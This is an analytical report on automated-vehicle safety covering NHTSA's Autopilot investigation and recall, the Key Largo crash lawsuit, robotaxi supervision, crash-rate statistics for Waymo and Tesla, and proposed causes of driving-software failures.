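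The agency also used recorded data to determine how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78%, the driver steered that late or not at all. So in at least 60% of the incidents, the driver neither braked nor steered until the last second, if at all. One second of hard braking slows a car by only about 16 mph.

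NHTSA described a March 2023 crash in North Carolina in which a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit a child getting off a school bus. An air ambulance took the child to hospital with serious injuries. NHTSA concluded from public information that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the child, and could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

These percentages describe only crashes. If drivers caught 999 of every 1,000 errors, NHTSA's file would still contain only the one they missed. Nobody can work out from the 82% how often drivers fail to react, or whether drivers using Autopilot fail more often than others. Drivers of ordinary cars also brake late in many of their crashes, because those who brake in time usually don't crash. The data do establish that lack of time was not the main obstacle in more than half of the measurable cases.

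NHTSA also found that drivers crashed while meeting Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged. These drivers therefore passed the attention monitoring even though they were not ready to act.

### Why people stop watching

Watching for something that rarely happens is difficult, even for people who are trying. Psychologists began to study the problem during the Second World War, after radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. In laboratory tests, people watching for rare signals typically start to miss more of them within about half an hour.

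Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, described the same difficulty in cars in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes* (Krisher, 2024). She said her research had shown that once a system takes over the steering, the driver's brain has little left to do. A driver can face the road and still be "a million miles away", she said, and no monitoring technology can force them to pay attention. Her comments to the reporter did not include figures, and she was also an expert witness against Tesla in the lawsuit described below. Still, the limit she describes is real, because monitoring can measure where a driver is looking but not what they are thinking about.

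Vigilance also gets harder as the software improves. Suppose a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one error in 100. Together they let through one error every 100,000 miles. If the software improves to one error every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one in ten, the result is still one uncaught error every 100,000 miles. These numbers are invented, and a real driver's attention might fall by less. The example shows only that a better Level 2 system doesn't necessarily make the car and driver safer together.

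Overtrusting drivers look away because they expect the car to cope. This differs from boredom, which can make drivers lose concentration even when they know the car could fail. The best-documented example of overtrust is George McGee's crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. McGee was driving his Model S home on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, killing Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Angulo.

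McGee testified that he understood before the crash that it was his job, not the car's, to respond to a stop sign, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). He also testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. These beliefs are compatible, because a driver can accept responsibility for the road and still count on the car to save them if they make a mistake.

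The source of McGee's trust is less clear. The plaintiffs pointed to a Tesla commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", and to a 2017 talk in which Musk predicted that in about two years owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements, and he didn't think they had influenced his purchase. He said he had probably watched videos online, including one of drivers using the car hands-free. He may have come to trust the car more from his own uneventful trips than from any of these.

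Drivers can also be mistaken about which functions are active. In the override crashes that NHTSA analysed, drivers had apparently turned off the steering without noticing, while cruise control held the car's speed. At Key Largo, by contrast, the car kept steering while McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster than 45 mph, the cruise control limit on that kind of road. About a minute before the crash, a message on the display warned that cruise control would not brake.

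Six years later, Tesla and the plaintiffs still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic emergency braking, even though they had engineers, lawyers and the car's recorded data. A driver has only a few symbols on a screen and a general sense of what the car usually does.

### Weak monitoring and permissive operation

A manufacturer can limit the harm from inattention by checking closely that the driver is watching, or by restricting the system to roads where inattention is less likely to be fatal. After comparing Autopilot with rival Level 2 systems, NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" because the company combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with permissive rules on using Autopilot.

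Autopilot required relatively little evidence that the driver was paying attention, and it also worked on ordinary roads. This combination matters more than either feature alone. A driver who looks away on a motorway without junctions meets fewer sudden hazards, because there is no cross traffic and there are few pedestrians. A system that works on ordinary roads needs a more attentive driver, because a stop sign, a turning lorry or a parked car can appear at any time.

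McGee was driving on Card Sound Road, a rural road with one lane each way, no median barrier and almost no street lighting. Pedestrians use it and cars often stop beside it. Tesla's manual limited Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him switch it on. The software limited cruise control to 45 mph, which it could do only by detecting that the car was not on a highway. Tesla could presumably have used the same information to keep Autosteer off, as the NTSB had urged manufacturers to do after similar crashes.

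NHTSA thought two other design choices made inattention more likely. Autosteer's resistance to steering corrections could discourage drivers from taking part in driving, and the name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control. Rival manufacturers generally chose names with words like "assist" or "team", which imply that the driver and the system work together.

Because manufacturers learn about crashes in different ways, the agency did not rely on comparing crash counts alone. It also considered how the crashes unfolded and whether an attentive driver could have avoided them. Its finding is therefore good evidence that Tesla's combination was unusual and that inattentive drivers were crashing with it, but it doesn't show how many of those crashes a rival's design would have prevented.

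### The recall and the crashes that followed

Tesla filed recall 23V838 in December 2023 to address these problems in about two million cars. NHTSA lists the five parts of the remedy:

1. To reduce confusion about what is active, Tesla added an option to switch on Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this option, a driver who overrides the steering turns off cruise control as well, and the car slows down noticeably.
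2. For roads other than highways, Tesla made the attention requirements stricter as the car approaches traffic controls such as signals and stop signs.
3. Tesla increased monitoring in the moments after a driver switches on Autopilot.
4. Drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings lose Autopilot for a week. The suspension comes after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available.
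5. In the Model 3 and Model Y, Tesla enlarged the warning text and moved it higher on the central screen.

Four of these measures are meant to get drivers to pay attention, and the single-pull option is meant to make it obvious when the automated steering has stopped. None of them keeps Autopilot off roads with cross traffic or would help a driver who is paying attention but is surprised by what the car does.

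The suspension is probably the most substantial change because it penalizes drivers for inattention that the car has already recorded. McGee had received 23 such shutdowns, known as strikeouts, in three months. On his last trip he had already had one and was one chime away from another. The monitoring had detected his inattention, but according to the District Court's order, Tesla recorded this history without significantly restricting his use of Autopilot. If the suspension rule had existed in 2019 and counted strikeouts in the same way, he would have reached the limit at least four times.

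The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road that received the update, so owners had to find it in a menu. Drivers who don't realise that a steering correction can leave cruise control on are unlikely to look for the option. NHTSA's testers could also change the setting while driving.

Twenty crashes in cars that had received the remedy for recall 23V838 helped prompt NHTSA to open recall query RQ24009 on 25 April 2024. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of traction, and five followed an unnoticed steering override. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists no injuries in these crashes. The remedy had not eliminated any of the three types of crash.

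The count of crashes after the recall can't establish whether the remedy reduced them. NHTSA's earlier review had found 216 crashes of the same three types in about a year, or 18 a month, compared with roughly five a month after the recall. But the later count was preliminary, cars received the update gradually, and some reports arrive months after a crash. Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turn lanes, so any fall might be unrelated to the recall.

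The agency asked Tesla for the evidence that would settle the matter, including weekly mileage with and without the remedy, the number of warnings, and how many owners had switched on the single-pull option. It also asked whether Tesla had tested the changes on human participants or predicted how many crashes they would prevent. By then, Tesla had already altered one part of the remedy, the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after activation.

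Koopman told Krisher that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy to see what they could get away with". The public documents can't confirm that motive. His narrower criticism was that he saw little sign of analysis showing the changes would improve safety, which matches what NHTSA was asking.

Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or about 99%, by late January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA does not appear to have announced a closure of the recall query, an upgrade or a further recall by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the query.

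### Tesla's case for driver responsibility

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla over the Key Largo crash, and their case has become the main public test of the company's argument that the driver is responsible.

An earlier jury had accepted that argument in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking, and the jurors found that Tesla was not to blame, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The Benavides case was the first with a victim who was neither in the Tesla nor supervising it. A driver may accept a risk by choosing to rely on Autopilot, but the two people beside the Tahoe had not made that choice.

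Tesla had a strong argument for blaming McGee. He told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and was looking down. He agreed that he would have been able to see the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or about 11 seconds away at 62 mph. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been distracted in a car without Autopilot, and drivers of ordinary cars had run the same stop sign. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and that it had given extensive warnings.

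Business groups developed the argument in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The plaintiffs had claimed that the car was defective because it lacked a way to block Autopilot in unsuitable places, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups respond that these features were not widely available in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time. They add that braking for objects beside the road would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

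The objection about false braking is serious, but the argument about availability is weaker for the other two features. General Motors had been selling a Cadillac since 2017 with hands-free steering that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's gaze. One expensive model doesn't make these features standard, but it shows that a manufacturer could build them. A gaze camera would also have suited this crash, because McGee was reaching for the floor rather than daydreaming with his eyes on the road.

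Judge Beth Bloom wrote before the trial that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that she also noted drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a touchscreen manual. Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but she let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages because a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life" (Fortune, 2025).

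According to the car's data, while McGee was reaching for his phone, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it gave him no audible warning and never used its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the impact. Because McGee had not been paying attention, the alert came too late for him to prevent the crash. Even if he had seen it at once and taken 1.5 seconds to react, he would have had about four metres in which to brake, and would have hit the Tahoe at roughly 60 mph.

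The plaintiffs' argument about the brakes was also incomplete, because their expert, Alan Moore, acknowledged that he had never conclusively said automatic emergency braking should have activated. It is easier to argue for a warning, since a false alarm does much less harm than braking hard for no reason on an open road.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the award was $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. The 33% is the jurors' judgement about blame, not an estimate of how many such crashes a different design would prevent.

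Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

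The two sides' supporters also disagree about how the verdict will affect future cars. The business groups call such liability an "innovation tax" and say it will lead companies to abandon useful safety features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products, Curley (2026) reported in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*. Both effects are possible, and both groups have a stake in the outcome. The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when Curley (2026) reported Tesla's latest argument, that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash, in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

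Whatever the appeals court decides, making the driver legally responsible is a weak way to prevent this kind of crash. McGee knew the rule, had received repeated warnings and still looked away. Tesla accepted in its recall filing that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Drivers should watch the road, but if a company can predict that many won't, it can design the car accordingly.

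### Paid operators and remote staff

Robotaxi companies have more control over their safety operators than Tesla has over its customers. They can train operators, limit their shifts, put two in a car and dismiss those who break the rules. They can also tell operators which faults to expect from the latest software, while private owners usually have to discover those faults on their own.

| Supervisor | How they learn of an error | Likely reason for missing it |
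|---|---|---|
| Driver of a Level 2 car | By watching the road, or from a warning | Distraction, overtrust, or too little time |
| Safety operator in a robotaxi | By watching the road, or from a warning | Boredom during long shifts, or too little time |
| Remote assistant | Usually when the car asks for help | The car doesn't ask, or the assistant misjudges the scene |

These advantages disappear if the company doesn't use them. Uber had cabin cameras, but its managers seldom checked the recordings, and the operator in the Tempe crash spent much of the trip looking down. Paying operators to watch also doesn't remove the difficulty of staying alert for rare errors. An operator who covers 160 miles in a shift would see about three errors a day if the software fails every 50 miles. If it fails every 20,000 miles, the operator would wait about 125 shifts, or half a working year, for one error,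 and would still have to respond within seconds.

Better supervision of the operators can reduce inattention, but it can't give them more time to react. If a car swerves with little warning, as Avride's did, the company has to fix the software or limit how quickly the car can move sideways, because a more attentive operator would react only slightly faster.

Remote assistants don't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, because they only need to pay attention when the car requests help. But they depend on the car to detect that it needs help. If its software is confident in a bad manoeuvre, as Avride's was, it won't request help.

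Working remotely also limits what staff can do. If a remote assistant takes five seconds to open the camera feeds and understand the scene, a car travelling at 25 mph covers 56 metres in that time. Remote assistance is therefore useful mainly for a car that has already stopped or can safely wait.

Supervision can fail even after a robotaxi has stopped and asked for help. In Austin in January 2026, an assistant gave one such car a wrong answer about a school bus. Neither a sudden emergency nor a missed request explains the mistake. Repetition could contribute to such errors. An assistant who answers similar questions all day, nearly always with the same answer, may begin to expect that answer, much as a driver comes to expect that the car will brake.

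## How often do these failures happen?

Nobody has published how often automated cars run red lights, pass stopped school buses or drive into closed lanes. The available figures are mostly for crashes. Waymo publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate its crash rate, which is well below that of human drivers in the same areas. Tesla claims a similar advantage for FSD, but its evidence is much weaker.

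### Why a count of reports isn't a rate

Standing General Order reports cover crashes but not the total distance driven, so they can't be used alone to calculate a crash rate. Tesla had filed nearly 4,000 Level 2 reports by September 2026, about 85% of the industry's total, according to Lambert's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026). Lambert harshly criticises Tesla's reporting, but he believes that Tesla's customers drive further with these systems on than other companies' customers do, so the large number is not necessarily a problem. Electrek counted a record 264 Tesla reports for September 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three*. That could mean that the software is getting worse or that more people are using it.

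Mileage data would help settle both questions, but NHTSA doesn't require companies to report it. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained about this gap in a June letter to the agency, published by Senator Markey's office (2026).

Different reporting thresholds also distort comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers. Robotaxi companies have to report minor scrapes that an ordinary driver wouldn't report to the police. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, examined 736 public-road crashes in which the automation was on and estimated that only 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to report (Carrier Management, 2026). Comparing all 736 with police statistics would make the robotaxis look more than four times as crash-prone as they were.

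Some crashes also appear in the files more than once. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, started with 3,773 filings on automated driving systems. Of these, 437 were extra versions of the same report and another 363 covered a crash already in the data, so at least a fifth were duplicates. Often two companies, such as Cruise and General Motors or Waymo and its contractor Transdev, had reported the same event.

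Towing is a poor guide to crash severity in these reports because operators will tow a robotaxi that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is light. Jang found that tow trucks removed only the automated car in 791 crashes and removed the other vehicle in 159.

The crashes and miles used to calculate a rate also have to come from the same places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 incidents per million automated miles, but its incidents came from several jurisdictions and its miles only from California. It found a slight rise in the number of incidents and a fall in the rate per mile, though either trend could easily be due to chance.

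Chance affects crash counts most when the counts are small. Tesla's Austin robotaxis had 14 reported crashes by January 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). Even if the risk per mile never changed, the number of crashes would vary from one period to the next. Statisticians usually describe this variation with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently at a steady average rate.

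The 95% interval for the expected number of crashes over that distance is about 7.7 to 23.5. With an average of 7.7, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing 14 or more crashes, and with an average of 23.5, only a 2.5% chance of seeing 14 or fewer. The true risk could therefore be little more than half the risk calculated from the 14 crashes, or two-thirds higher.

Uncertainty about mileage widens the range of possible crash rates. If the cars had driven exactly 800,000 miles (an invented figure), the rate would be between 10 and 29 crashes per million miles. If they could have driven anywhere from 600,000 to a million miles, the rate would be between 8 and 39. Even an exact rate wouldn't measure the software alone, because Tesla had staff in some of the cars and other staff watching remotely, ready to take control.

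### What Tesla doesn't hear about

Tesla's cars can send crash data to the company over the mobile network. Most of the rival Level 2 manufacturers that NHTSA questioned in its Autopilot investigation rely mainly on customers' claims to learn of crashes. Tesla may therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars are just as dangerous.

Tesla also misses many crashes. A car can report a crash only if it has a signal and its antenna still works. Even then, Tesla mostly receives data from crashes that set off an air bag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. Air bags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telemetry had missed, and concluded that the company doesn't learn of every severe crash. Tesla's total is therefore probably an undercount, even though it is probably also too high to compare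 fairly with its rivals' totals.

Tesla can also overlook a crash after receiving the data. In the investigation of FSD in poor visibility, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that involved FSD. Labels are tags that let engineers search recordings for conditions such as fog. Because of these limits, NHTSA suspects under-reporting, but it did not estimate how many crashes were missing.

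### What the redactions hide

For the crashes it does report, Tesla asks NHTSA to withhold all three details that companies can ask to keep confidential. According to Lambert, Tesla has withheld 99.9% of its narratives every year, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. NHTSA can read the full reports, so the redactions mainly affect outsiders.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported on new federal filings. Two crashes near Naples, Florida, probably among the three, show how little the public versions of these filings contain.

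On 30 September, a Model X left the road at night, hit a traffic-light pole and rolled over, killing a passenger. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash* reports that Tesla confirmed a driver-assistance system had been on and disclosed other details, including a speed of 39 mph and damage to the front and roof. Tesla also told NHTSA that it had video and recorded data. The disclosures don't show whether the system was Autopilot or FSD, or whether it steered towards the pole. The driver might also have overridden the steering without noticing, as in many earlier Autopilot crashes.

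On 31 May, a Model 3 hit a lorry that had overturned across a motorway and a man who had stopped to help. The man and two of the Tesla's passengers died. The crash resembles earlier ones in which Autopilot failed to brake for a stationary vehicle, but the disclosed fields don't show whether the car detected the lorry or whether anyone braked. According to UA.News, the report appeared among September's filings, more than three months after the crash. Tesla may have learned of it late, as with the fatal FSD crash of November 2023.

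The missing narratives matter even more for two fatal crashes in October 2025, described in TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*. In each, a Tesla stopped on a motorway and another vehicle hit it. The software may have braked for an obstacle that didn't exist, or it may have stopped the car because the driver had fallen asleep or become ill, which would be reasonable. TechRadar adds that NHTSA is investigating how Tesla reports its Level 2 crashes.

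### Waymo and human drivers

To compare a robotaxi fleet with human drivers, researchers need a human crash rate for similar roads. Suppose people crash six times per million miles in a city's centre and twice in its suburbs. For robotaxis that drive 70% of their miles in the centre, the matching human rate is 4.8 crashes per million miles. If human drivers do a quarter of their driving in the centre, their citywide average is 3. Robotaxis with three crashes per million miles would match that average, but they would crash 38% less often than people driving in the same mix of places.

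Waymo's researchers adjust for this. Their main peer-reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel and sorted the crashes into eleven types. According to Jang, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives other headline results. A later analysis on Waymo's website runs through June 2026 and covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

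A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of crash reports. It is useful because it also compared Waymo with human drivers in the newest cars, many of which have automatic braking and other safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results.

The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (2026), by Eric Teoh and colleagues at IIHS. They used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, left out crashes that people wouldn't normally report to the police, and compared the rest with human drivers' crashes in the same areas and years.

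| Analysis | Driverless miles | Compared with | Waymo's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, from Waymo | 56.7 million | Human drivers | 85% fewer serious injuries, 96% fewer crashes at junctions |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Over 270 million | Human drivers | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | All insured drivers | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
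| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Drivers of the newest cars | 86% fewer property claims, 90% fewer injury claims |
| Teoh and colleagues, from IIHS | About 50 million | Human drivers, motorways excluded | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |

Chance can't explain the lower crash rate IIHS found for Waymo. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (Jacobs) reports that Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, well above the 95% interval of 49 to 82 for an observed count of 64. The researchers had to judge which crashes were reportable, but even if they had missed half of them, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than the human rate.

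The advantage varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Collision Repair Mag reports that this figure is based on about 555,000 miles. The overall human rate would produce only two or three crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result substantially.

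It is still unclear whether the comparison is fair. Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Crashes on slower streets are milder regardless of the software. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo would compare less favorably with a sober, attentive driver.

Empty robotaxis also make the injury figures look better, because their crashes put fewer people at risk. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, this accounted for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often somebody was hurt. IIHS's figure for all police-reportable crashes is safer to quote because empty cars don't affect it.

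Waymo's and IIHS's human benchmarks also differ greatly. Waymo says its 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes, or 3.8 per million miles. IIHS's human rate for crashes of all kinds is only slightly higher, at 4.06. Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive, and in an earlier study its researchers also corrected for unreported human crashes. IIHS still found nearly the same reduction in injury crashes by a different method, which is reassuring.

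In January 2026, before the IIHS study appeared, David Zipper of MIT wrote in Bloomberg that "we don’t yet know" whether a robotaxi trip is safer than an equivalent human-driven one, as quoted in Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*. The study resolves much of that doubt for Waymo on city streets, but it compares areas and years, not equivalent trips. It also can't settle the question for deaths, because at the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, even 270 million miles of average driving would involve only about three.

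These results don't apply to other companies' robotaxis. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, while Cruise crashed much more often. The comparison covered only about a million miles for Waymo and about 750,000 for Cruise, but the difference in their crash rates was large.

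### Tesla's claims for FSD

In July 2025, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said that a car on FSD was ten times safer. In November, Musk showed shareholders a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes, and Tesla now says on its website that FSD is seven times safer than the average driver. In a Reuters investigation of these figures published in May 2026, ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method called it misleading marketing.

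Tesla's largest error was comparing its own crashes in which an air bag deployed with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, which are far more common. Air-bag crashes are a sensible measure for Tesla, since its telemetry captures them best, but the national data included a figure for those too. Using that figure, Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, found that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, not ten. Tesla has since removed Autopilot from the calculation but kept the mismatched comparison. The same rough correction would reduce the "seven times" figure to a little over two.

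Benedetti warned that even his figure doesn't show that FSD is three times safer, because the comparison has other flaws. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, so many of the cars in the national figures lack automatic braking. Drivers also use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and research suggests that people often turn such systems off when traffic gets complicated.

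The choice of roads alone can make FSD look much safer, even if it prevents no crashes. Suppose people crash once per million miles on city streets and once per four million on motorways, whether or not they use FSD. If 80% of FSD's miles were on motorways, its users would average 2.5 million miles between crashes. Drivers without FSD who did 30% of their miles on motorways would average about 1.3 million, so FSD would look almost twice as safe.

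Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule goes back 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from a bad manoeuvre and crashes six seconds later, Tesla doesn't count the crash. Of the 55 Autopilot override crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, 12 happened five seconds or more after the override. FSD's crashes may follow a different pattern, but the choice of window could affect Tesla's figures.

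Senator Markey's office repeated these objections in the June letter and added that Tesla may never count a crash violent enough to destroy the car's communications, even though it has already counted the car's miles. The senators asked NHTSA whether it had ever checked Tesla's claims and urged it to require mileage data. NHTSA had referred Reuters' questions about the claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment.

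Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions and doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the senators. It does acknowledge in its safety report that poor connectivity or damaged equipment may prevent it from recording some events. Tesla also warns customers to supervise FSD. This weakens the claim, because Tesla is comparing ordinary drivers with drivers helped by FSD, not with FSD driving alone.

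Tesla has a more direct measure of how often the software fails. Former employees told Reuters that screens in a Utah office displayed how many miles FSD drove between driver interventions. One said the figure went "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Interventions would reveal many failures that never become crashes, but they are an imperfect measure because cautious drivers take over when they don't need to and inattentive ones miss real errors.

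### How a safer fleet can repeat the same mistake

Waymo's cars can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still make mistakes that few people would make. Much of the improvement comes from avoiding common human errors. According to *Rise of the machines*, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers. Jang also found that single-vehicle crashes and turns across another vehicle's path made up a much smaller share of automated cars' crashes than of people's. Those shares are approximate, because the language model Jang used to classify the crashes matched the coded crash type in only 74% of the cases that could be checked.

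A software fault can add new errors without much effect on the total number of injury crashes. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 185 injury crashes in 270 million miles, compared with 1,026 expected for human drivers over the same distance. If a new fault had caused ten more, the reduction relative to human drivers would have been 81% instead of 82%. Many of the failures in the recall filings wouldn't affect this figure. Waymo's 24 entries into closed motorway lanes in 2026 apparently hurt nobody, and passing a school bus counts only if the car hits someone.

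Combining data from all cities can also make problems in one city harder to see. Waymo had driven about 221 million driverless miles by March 2026, but only about 21 million of them were in Austin and Atlanta, where most of the documented school-bus violations happened.

A fault in a fleet's shared software can recur in any car that encounters the same situation until the company fixes it, even while the fleet's overall crash rate stays low. By contrast, one human driver's mistake doesn't make other drivers more likely to repeat it.

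To measure such a fault, researchers need to know how often the cars meet the situation that triggers it. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, meets 2,000 stopped school buses, and illegally passes 20 of them. The cars fail at one in every 100 stopped buses, but that is only one violation every five million miles, which sounds negligible.

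## Do the failures have common causes?

Shared software can explain why cars in one fleet repeat the same mistake. It is much less clear whether Tesla's failures have anything in common with Waymo's or Uber's. Researchers and critics of the industry have proposed five explanations. Some are compatible, because one may explain why the software made an error and another why nobody caught it.

### Five explanations and what they predict

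The first explanation is that cars meet more kinds of situations on the road than any company can train or test for. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* argues that these "edge cases" decide whether automated cars are safe. A commentary in Communications of the ACM adds that nobody knows how to build a car that can handle them. If this is right, most crashes should involve unusual situations, and each fix should work for one kind of situation while crashes keep happening in others.

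An edge case can be an unusual combination of ordinary things. Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflections of red lights, would count as one. That combination may never have appeared in training. If such combinations count, it is hard to refute the claim that an edge case caused a crash, because any scene is unique when described in enough detail. A fair test would define rarity before the crash, for example by how often the combination occurs in the company's recordings, but companies don't publish those figures.

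A narrower explanation is that perception is weakest on unusual objects. Ed Olson, chief executive of the automated-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone carrying a disco ball down the street. If so, a car's logs should show that before the crash it missed an unusual object, misjudged its position or misclassified it, and better sensors or more training images should help.

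Cummings puts more weight on planning. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that the software can't judge whether its estimates are good enough to act on. Her example is a Cruise robotaxi that began a left turn in June 2022, wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn, and stopped in its path. The crash injured people in both cars. If she is right, logs should show cars making decisive manoeuvres on doubtful data. In this case the manoeuvre was braking, so programming a planner to stop whenever it is unsure would not always be safe.

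The fourth explanation is that people can't sustain the supervision these systems need. Cummings has made this argument about drivers, and she told Axios' *Future of Mobility* that communication delays or a stressed remote operator could also put lives at risk. Koopman (2023) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that automation a driver has to supervise is a convenience and doesn't contribute to safety. This explanation predicts crashes in which a person had time to act and didn't, but it can't explain why the software made the error.

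Finally, the failures may come from companies' decisions about testing, release and deployment. Koopman, for example, has criticized Waymo's quick fixes, and in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* he counted at least two failed attempts to stop its cars from passing school buses. If company decisions are the main cause, the same failure should recur after a hurried fix, and companies with similar technology should have different safety records.

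Koopman supports several of these explanations without contradicting himself. *Weekly News*, an automated-vehicle safety newsletter, quotes him as writing that "edge cases are never going away". If that is true, a company can't wait until it has solved them all, and the important decision is how to handle the unsolved ones. He recommends remote assistance, although his slides for *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026) include a case in Austin where a robotaxi passed a school bus after a remote worker gave a wrong answer.

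### Attempts to classify many crashes

The best-known attempt to sort crashes by cause is Cummings's study of more than 200 crashes of Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars in California between December 2021 and November 2023. She turned to causes after deciding that comparisons of crash rates were not statistically sound. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) gives her main results:

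- In nearly half of the crashes, another vehicle struck the automated car from behind.
- About half involved the car detecting an object that didn't exist.
- About 10% resulted from a failure to detect an object.
- Nearly a third resulted from unexpected actions by other road users.

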